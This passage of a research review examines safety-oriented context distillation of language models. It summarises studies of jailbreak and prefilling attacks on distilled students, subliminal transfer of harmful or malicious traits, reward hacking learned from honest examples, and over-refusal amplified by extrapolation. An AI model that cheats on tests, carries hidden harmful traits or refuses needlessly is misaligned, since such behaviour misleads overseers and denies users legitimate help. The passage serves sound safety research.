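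In the first row, the odds of refusal are 1.5 to 1 without the prompt and 9 to 1 with it, a sixfold increase. Setting a = 1 multiplies them by six again, to 54 to 1. In the second row, the teacher makes a systematic error, and extrapolation raises the chance of refusal above half. Neither exact imitation nor choosing the teacher's most likely answer could do that. Extrapolation can do it only because the prompt already made refusal more likely. The last row has the same numbers as the second, but the result is over-refusal. The calculation depends only on how the prompt changes the probabilities, so it increases needless caution as much as useful caution.

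In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on mathematics and programming. Each teacher was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student, trained with reinforcement learning in one of the two subjects. The formula therefore contrasted a model before and after training, rather than a model with and without a prompt.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
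| Original student | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, a = 0.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Ordinary distillation reproduced the teacher's performance almost exactly, and extrapolation scored one or two points higher than the teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead. At a = 0.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. The experiments show that a student can exceed its teacher this way, but they did not test safety, so they do not show that a safety prompt provides a suitable direction for extrapolation.

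The instability comes from phrases that the prompt makes many times more likely. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of one in a million without the prompt and one in a thousand with it. At a = 1, the student uses it about half the time. Yang, Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the student exploits tokens whose ratios are unreasonably large. Their extrapolated students also wrote longer answers as a increased. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the teacher's probabilities as a reward, and argues that developers must check how reliable that reward is on the student's own text.

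Contrastive training for safety has already magnified style in this way. In early trials of RLCD, the student learned that it could easily raise its reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When the prompts asked only for harmlessness, the student often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Even in the main experiment, its refusals were repetitive. In a fixed-length sample of its answers, 43% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 67% for the context-distilled student. Yang, Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible in everything except the quality the developer wants to change.

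## Does the student hold up better against jailbreaks and in new situations?

Wu et al. found that distilled students resisted fixed collections of jailbreaks better than prompted models did. It is less clear whether students also hold up better against an attacker who adapts to them. Fu et al. and Liu et al. ran adaptive attacks on their students, with mixed results, but not on the prompted teachers. How well a student holds up in new situations depends on what it learns from the training examples and what the model could already do.

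### Ordinary requests and deliberate attacks

A student that gives fewer harmful answers to ordinary requests than another student can still be easier to jailbreak. Fu and colleagues tested students trained with OPSA, their on-policy method, and with the off-policy method ThinkSafe, using plain requests from the HarmBench collection and jailbreaks based on HarmBench requests. For some models, the student that was safer on plain requests gave more harmful answers to the jailbreaks than the other student did.

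| Model and test | Harmful answers, ThinkSafe student | Harmful answers, OPSA student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain requests | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, iterative search | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B, plain requests | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B, human-written jailbreaks | 10.8% | 20.9% |

Different classifiers judged the plain requests and the attacks, so the comparison across each row is more reliable than the one down each column.

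Testing whether a student withstands attacks that defeat its teacher also requires a new attack designed for the student. A jailbreak tuned to the teacher may fail on the student only because it was tuned to a different model. The best-known example of mistaking such a failure for robustness comes from image recognition. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot and colleagues trained a network to classify images, then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities. An attack that slightly alters an image to cause a wrong answer succeeded about 95% of the time against the first network and less than 0.5% of the time against the second.

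A year later, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both networks. The second network was hardly more robust than the first. Distillation had made its probabilities so extreme that the older attacks could no longer measure which changes to an image would help fool it. The extreme probabilities came from a setting specific to that method, so the result is not a reason to expect context distillation to fail in the same way. But it means that a low success rate for existing attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

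### Why a prompt may be easier to defeat

A safety prompt and a jailbreak are both text in the model's context. The user cannot delete the prompt, but can add text that can weaken its influence on the answer. Training changes the parameters, which the model uses to process every input, so no message can remove the change. This protection is only partial, because a message can still affect which trained behaviors the model shows. Jailbreaks also work on models with extensive safety training.

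Wu and colleagues' results fit this argument, since nearly all of their students' advantage over the prompted models came from requests written to get past safety training. But nobody revised those requests in response to the students' answers.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared how well trained and prompted personas hold up under pressure. They gave three open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 11 personas, each described in about ten first-person statements. A separate model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests with these statements in its prompt. The student learned to favor those answers over its own unprompted ones, and then trained on 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked with a copy of itself. The trained personas withstood attempts to break the role-play better than personas created with a system prompt or by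 activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs.

This comparison includes a deployable prompt but not the prompted GLM model that served as the teacher. It also measures whether a persona persists, not whether the model gives harmful answers. Persistence is an advantage only when the trained character is safe, and one of the 11 personas was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

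### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training often changes little beyond the start of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) describes. This is the main reason to doubt that training makes a model robust. A model may have learned to begin with a refusal without learning to stop once it has begun to comply. Attackers can exploit this by supplying the opening of the model's reply themselves (prefilling).

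In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base version (the model before safety training) was about 1.8 at the first token of an answer to a harmful request and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They attribute the decline to the training signal, which is stronger for early tokens because every later token depends on them.

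To test whether the unchanged later tokens were a real weakness, the researchers changed how the safety-trained model chose each token. They lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. The success rate of prefilled answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most tests of general ability changed little. For the affected tokens, this is the same extrapolation that can take a student beyond its prompt, except that it starts from the base model instead of the unprompted one.

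Bach and colleagues then trained a similar correction into Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attacks that prefilled the start of the model's answer succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 23%. A gradient-based attack, which needs access to the model's parameters, succeeded 0.4% of the time, down from 51%. The student imitated an extrapolated teacher only on mathematics problems. On 330 harmful examples, a separate penalty made the tokens that the base model favored less likely, so the penalty probably explains more of the gain than the imitation does.

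How far into an answer safety training works also depends on how developers arrange the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Those models also better resisted attacks that prefill the start of an answer.

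Context distillation could produce either result. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher differed from the unprompted model mostly in the first ten tokens, so a student that imitates it may learn shallow safety. But in on-policy training, the student sometimes begins to comply with a harmful request and the teacher scores what follows, so the student could learn to stop partway through.

### Adaptive attacks on distilled students

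Fu and colleagues attacked five models with four kinds of jailbreak, using 159 harmful behaviors. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Attack | Original models | ThinkSafe students | OPSA students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Prefilled answers | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Iterative search | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% |

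Both kinds of training made all four attacks much less successful. OPSA was clearly better than ThinkSafe only against prefilled answers. Two of its students, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, gave no harmful answers in 477 attempts each.

Fu and colleagues attribute this result to the way OPSA concentrates its corrections on the first tokens of an answer. That explanation seems incomplete, because a prefilled opening replaces some of those tokens. The students must also have learned how to continue after a bad opening, as on-policy training should teach them to do. The test was also fairly mild, because it used the same opening for every request, the model could still reason afterward, and the judge scored only the final answer.

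Under iterative search, in which another model keeps revising the request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. The attack succeeded 34% of the time against OPSA and 26% against ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B, 13% and 9% on Qwen3-8B, and 21% and 18% on R1-Distill-8B. OPSA did better on the other two models, by five and nine percentage points. To save computing power, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter attacker instead of the larger one in the original method, so a larger attacker might succeed more often.

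The worst-case results for human-written jailbreaks were poor. For four of the five OPSA students (all but Qwen3-8B), at least 96% of the behaviors had one or more successful jailbreaks among 339 attempts. A patient attacker with a list of known jailbreaks could still get nearly any of these harmful answers from most of the students.

Liu and colleagues attacked several versions of Qwen3-4B, using 100 harmful requests and three kinds of search. Their method, EOPSA, trains only on the tokens most relevant to safety. STAR-1 trains on about 1,000 selected examples of safe reasoning. The table gives defense rates, so higher is better.

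| Model | Iterative search | Tree search | Gradient-based attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 74% | 79% | 75% |
| ThinkSafe | 95% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| STAR-1 | 97% | 100% | 55% | 84% |
| OPSA | 98% | 96% | 63% | 86% |
| EOPSA | 100% | 100% | 83% | 94% |

EOPSA had the best average and stopped every attempt by the two attacks that don't need access to the model's parameters. The ranking changed under the gradient-based attack, which broke the OPSA and STAR-1 students more easily than the original model. Training that helped against two attacks therefore seems to have hurt against the third. OPSA's 16-point drop is unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 requests, but EOPSA's 83% is too close to the original model's 79% and ThinkSafe's 88% to rank the three with confidence. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the OPSA student became weaker than the original.

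Neither study attacked the prompted teacher. In both, the teacher's context labels the request as harmful, so no real attacker would face that system. A developer would learn more by attacking the original model with a fixed safety prompt, searching for new attacks against it and allowing the same number of attempts as for the student. Earlier experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Wu and colleagues tested a fixed prompt, but not against adaptive attacks. Ganguli and colleagues had people attack a prompted model, but did not report separate results for its distilled version.

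### Safety after further training

No prompt can stop someone who has a model's parameters from training it further, and even training on harmless data can weaken safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation can pass on resistance to this damage. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its initial training data as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The students started from an ordinary model of the same size and also trained on standard instruction and safety data. The researchers then trained every model on school mathematics problems and measured harmful answers before and after.

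| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with standard safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary model with standard safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy student of SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy student of SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

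SafeLM's two students were almost equally safe at first, but the mathematics training reduced the off-policy student's safety far more. This is stronger evidence for on-policy training than the results of the attacks on OPSA. To explain the difference, Shang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the students gave to harmful words. At the points where the original model would have written those words, on-policy training had lowered their probabilities much more than off-policy training had.

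The third row is the closest to context distillation, because the teacher's safety came from ordinary training. That student lost as much of its safety as a model trained directly, so on-policy training alone did not make safety durable. The teacher's unusual initial training mattered too. Even the best student was less robust than SafeLM. When the researchers replaced a fifth or more of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the student's advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared.

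Other researchers have used distillation to remove an ability altogether. Unlearning methods try to make a model lose an unwanted ability, but a little further training often brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the ability was much harder to restore in a new network trained to imitate such a model than in the model itself. The new network copied the wanted behavior without acquiring the ability still hidden in the original.

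Distillation leaves a student without an unwanted ability only if the student did not already have it. Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students, one copied from the bilingual model and one with random parameters, to match the English-only model almost perfectly. When both were later trained on Korean, the copy of the bilingual model learned it much faster, while the randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

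Starting from random parameters is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the student before distillation. Its starting parameters are

θ = (1 − α)·θ_T + αβN,

where θ_T are the teacher's parameters, N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. A larger α makes the ability harder to restore but requires more training to repair the rest of the model. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

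In context distillation, the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, which corresponds to α = 0. It can therefore learn to refuse while keeping the abilities needed for harmful answers. A jailbreak could still bring out those abilities, though Lee, Foote and colleagues tested only whether further training would.

An experiment by Shang and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They distilled a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its training data into a student that already had such knowledge. The student then scored 31.3% on a biology test and only 32.0% after mathematics training, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the two findings can both be true, because Shang and colleagues trained on unrelated material, while Lee, Foote and colleagues used a harder test, training directly on what the student was supposed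 to have lost.

### Refusals that made students less safe

Imitating a safer model can even make a student less safe than it was before. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. They trained three smaller models on these answers, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The teacher, o1-mini, gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

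| Student | Before training | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but repeated training runs confirmed the other two. The researchers found similar increases in larger models from the same families, including almost seven points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

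Part of the problem was the kind of answer the students imitated. A language model classified 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which were safe but came close to harmful material, such as careful discussions of sensitive history or responses to unsafe role-play. After training on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training. Gemma still became less safe, so the boundary answers do not explain all of the damage.

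Aya's students, by contrast, became much safer in many languages when they learned from a prompted model. But the undistilled Aya was not very safe, and safety examples were only a small part of the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues started with models that were already fairly safe and trained them on a large set of answers to harmful requests. Their teacher was also a different model from the students, a mismatch that self-distillation avoids. Even with self-distillation, a developer should still check whether training has made the model less safe.

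### Beyond the training examples

A prompt has an advantage in a new situation because it is still in the context. The student has only what it learned from the training examples, and that may not extend to every case the prompt would cover.

The effects of training can carry over to new languages, but they don't always make the student safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their students in Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from the training data. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell by about three percentage points in both. Qwen gave unusable answers to 87% of the Swahili requests before training. Afterward, more of its answers made sense, but more were also harmful. A model can therefore look safe when tested in a language it barely knows, then give more harmful answers as it becomes more fluent.

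Maiya and colleagues found a broader change in character. They told each model to choose one of two traits to adopt, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. Another model then guessed the choice from the answers to ordinary user requests. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same personas. The training affected traits and requests beyond its examples, but the test measured manner and included no new kinds of danger.

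What the examples teach may matter more than how closely they resemble the new situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

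These experiments suggest that a student may learn more from answers that explain a refusal than from refusals alone, though none of the experiments distilled a safety prompt. OPSA prompts its teacher to give "a brief, clear refusal only", which leaves the student little explanation to learn from.

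## Which of the teacher's faults does the student inherit?

A student can inherit faults that appear in none of its training examples. In several experiments, models picked up preferences, unsafe behavior or a habit of cheating from text that researchers had screened to remove examples of them. This happens most easily when teacher and student start from the same parameters, as they normally do in context distillation. The student already has every fault of the unprompted model, so this section covers only the faults that a prompt or hint adds.

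### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it write number sequences. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the numbers without the prompt. The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students trained on computer code written by the teacher also picked up its preference. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

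The researchers also trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, a model that gives malicious answers. Those students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy says she suspects that some meaningful references survived the filter. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

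The owl experiment is ordinary off-policy context distillation, except that the training requests have nothing to do with the prompt. It worked mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let one small training step on the trait move the teacher's parameters by Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its parameters move by

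Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever inputs it trains on, and it usually moves a little toward it.

Suppose a model has just two parameters, u and v. Its liking for owls is u + v, and its preference for the number 7 is u − 2v. Training the teacher to like owls raises both parameters by 0.1, which also lowers its preference for 7 by 0.1. A student trained only to match that change in preference for 7 lowers u by 0.02 and raises v by 0.04, so its liking for owls rises by 0.02. In a different model where liking for owls is u − v, the same training on 7 would lower that liking by 0.06.

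The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the effect through a whole training run. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It still reached 55% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives 10%. Its updates pointed only very slightly toward the digit task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Removing that small component from each update reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

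The guarantee covers the direction of the student's change but not its size. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhang and Chen gave a teacher a hidden error in recognizing clothes and trained students on its answers about digits. Almost none of the error reached the student with ordinary image-recognition networks, but about 41% did with a small, simple network. Li, Ying and colleagues show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) that the number of outputs the student matches also limits the transfer. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so this limit restricts transfer little in context distillation.

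### When the trait comes from a prompt

The theorem does not strictly cover a prompted teacher, because prompting changes only the context and leaves the parameters unchanged, so Δ is zero. However, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to changing a bias parameter there, so the prompted teacher behaves almost as if its parameters had shifted slightly.

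When the researchers removed the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the students did acquire it. Training gave the students a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. For four of the 16 animals, the vector could not change the original model's preference, and students did not acquire the preference either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that, across 30 students, the average student moved 26% as far as the prompt had moved its teacher, in the same direction.

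Traits that a student picks up from a prompted teacher can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of parameters to a model and trains only those. The trait transferred most strongly with a moderate number of added parameters, and did not transfer when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the test resembling the training. One student named the wolf as its favorite animal 50% of the time with its usual system prompt, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

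That does not make the effect an artifact in general. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it in a small model with all parameters trained, and also reports some transfer between models with different starting parameters. Among students that started from the same model as their teacher, 97% came to favor the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the initial training data differed, 19% did, with a typical gain of under one percentage point. A shared start therefore makes the transfer far stronger, though it is not necessary. These teachers had learned their preference through training, not from a prompt.

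Tang and colleagues got the same result with on-policy distillation. Filtering the text can't remove the teacher's preference in this method, because the preference reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities. Part of that signal was fairly easy to see, since the teacher ranked words related to its preferred animal among the ten most likely far more often than the original model did. Removing the animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

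A student can also inherit more from the teacher's probabilities than from its sampled text, and some of what it inherits may be unwanted. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. The predictions of a student that matched the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, while those of a student trained on the sampled words explained none. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in every game of computer chess. Students that matched its probabilities on number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

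### Unsafe behavior from harmless answers

Chess and owls are only stand-ins for safety. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured harmful answers directly. They found the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted it at increasing strengths so that the teacher refused less. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless requests. A control student trained on the unsteered model's answers to the same requests. The transfer ratio is

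τ = (student's attack success − control student's) / (steered teacher's attack success − unsteered teacher's),

so 0 means that nothing passed and 1 that everything did. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Steering strength | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
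| Llama-2 transfer ratio τ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio τ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its safety, and then became much less safe. The Qwen2.5 student's safety declined steadily, and by more. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original safety training made it more resistant to the signal. The position of the threshold is uncertain, however, because the Llama-2 teacher jumped from 45% to 94% between two settings, with no measurements in between.

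It is also unclear how hidden the signal was, because a teacher steered away from refusal may give harmless answers with fewer warnings, which a reader could notice. The researchers did not steer a teacher in a random direction to check whether any disturbance would do similar damage. Still, a filter for harmful content would have passed this data, and the Qwen2.5 student gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests.

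A safety prompt pushes a teacher the opposite way, toward refusal. Training on that teacher's answers to harmless requests could in principle make the student more cautious through the same mechanism, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Faults can also get past a filter without hidden signals. Azarbal and colleagues' *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which much of the problem was visible in the reasoning that preceded acceptable answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by cheating, which meant making an exception for the wrong case. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

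The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the same model on these examples without the prompt that invited cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the student cheated significantly more than the original model. A second student, trained on the same examples with the prompt left in place, cheated less.

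In one example, a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a special case to pass the test, and then wrote a correct program. The example passed the filter because the answer was honest, but the student also learned to think about cheating when nobody had suggested it. The model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning in the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified the incorrect test in 20%. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that rewarding the right outcomes may not be enough if the reasons behind them are wrong.

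To test whether a hidden signal (subliminal learning) was responsible instead, they trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the original prompt, so the effect did not require the student and teacher to start from the same model. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may also have contributed.

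The outcome probably depends on how often the model cheats before training. Training on honest answers makes it more honest, but training on the reasoning makes it suspicious of the tests, and a model that already cheats often can improve more from the answers. The researchers did not train a student on the programs alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. They found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. It is still a warning for methods such as deliberative alignment, where the student imitates the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

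### Training under a worse prompt

Azarbal and colleagues use the term "recontextualization" for this change of prompt between writing answers and training on them. It can also help the developer. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it, so the student learns to behave well even when it has permission not to.

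An invented example shows how this could make the student safer than its teacher. Suppose the model cheats 2% of the time under a prompt that discourages cheating, 10% with no prompt and 30% under a prompt that permits it. Suppose also that training divides the odds of cheating by the same number under every prompt.

| Prompt in use | Before training | After context distillation | After recontextualization |
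|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages cheating | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Permits cheating | 30% | 7% | 2% |

Context distillation brings the unprompted student down to the teacher's 2%. Recontextualization trains the student under the permissive prompt, so it has to close a larger gap, from 30% to 2%, and the same correction brings the unprompted student down to 0.5%. This advantage depends on the correction carrying over between prompts. If the student learns to behave better only under the permissive prompt, its unprompted behavior does not improve.

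Evidence from a related technique gives reason to doubt that assumption. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains a model on bad answers under a prompt that asks for them, so that the model misbehaves less when the prompt is removed. It also reports early signs that this weakens subliminal learning. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained this way can look safe in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also finds that the technique makes a behavior less common by default, but that the behavior can still be elicited. Recontextualization should carry less of this risk because it trains the model to behave well under the permissive prompt, but the results show that what a model learns can remain tied to the prompt used in training.

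### References to a solution the student never saw

The student can inherit a more obvious fault when its teacher sees information that it doesn't. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter teacher worked solutions to 725 competition problems. With eight attempts at each, it solved 96% of them, compared with 76% without the solutions. Its student, which saw only the questions, scored 56% on a separate competition, while the original model scored 66%. Some of the student's answers referred to "the given solution", although it had never received one.

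To find the source, the researchers looked at places where the teacher's and student's predictions for the next token differed strongly. They let the teacher, which this time had a private outline of the solution, continue from each place for up to 16 tokens. Signs of a correction, such as "Wait", appeared in 64 continuations, while 507 mentioned the outline. The teacher was often pushing the student toward text that makes sense only to a reader who has the outline.

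Du and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the teacher only as much of the outline as the student was ready to use. They also gave less weight to corrections whose continuations the student found entirely predictable or extremely surprising. In a check of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of the most surprising ones were leaks. With both changes, students solved 72.5% of problems across four competitions within eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with ordinary self-distillation.

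The safety equivalent would be a student that refuses because of a warning it was never given. This would be easy to notice if the student wrote "as the note says", but harder if it treated an ambiguous request as though someone had already labeled it harmful.

### What a filter can catch

Whether a filter catches a fault depends on where the fault appears and what the filter reads.

| Fault | Where it appears | What can catch it |
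|---|---|---|
| Occasional harmful answers | The final answer | A judge of harmfulness |
| Systematic errors that the judge shares | The final answer | A different judge, or human review |
| Copied over-caution | The final answer | A judge of helpfulness |
| Thoughts of cheating before an honest answer | The reasoning | A judge that reads the reasoning |
| References to hidden context, off-policy | The teacher's text | A search for telltale phrases |
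| References to hidden context, on-policy | The teacher's probabilities | Sample continuations from the teacher |
| Subliminal traits | Small shifts in many ordinary choices | Tests of the trained student |

Developers can sometimes weaken a subliminal trait without finding it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in one family of models. Switching to a student with a different starting point weakens the signal more reliably, but the method is then no longer self-distillation.

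That leaves testing the student, and the control that Konig and colleagues used suits context distillation well. The developer trains one student on the prompted model's answers and another on the unprompted model's answers to the same requests. Any difference in their behavior on unrelated tasks must come from the prompt or from chance, even if nobody can identify the training examples that caused it.

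## What does weak-to-strong training show about surpassing a supervisor?

A student trained only on a supervisor's answers can become more accurate than the supervisor. In the experiments that showed this, the student was a larger model that already knew more about the task. In context distillation, the student has the same knowledge as its prompted self, so it has less room to improve in this way. It can still improve where it has relevant knowledge that the prompt does not bring out.

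### Weak labels and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to use existing models to study a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples.
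2. They trained a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model from step 2 outperforms the small model that supervised it. Burns and colleagues measure its size by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

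where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is the score of the large model from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the wrong labels cost it nothing. A student can have a high PGR and still make many mistakes if the ceiling is low.

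The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | What the models had to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Answer two-way questions from 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
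| Chess | Find the best move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Reward modeling | Predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gains were smallest in reward modeling. Of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to safety training, because developers use reward models to score answers for RLHF.

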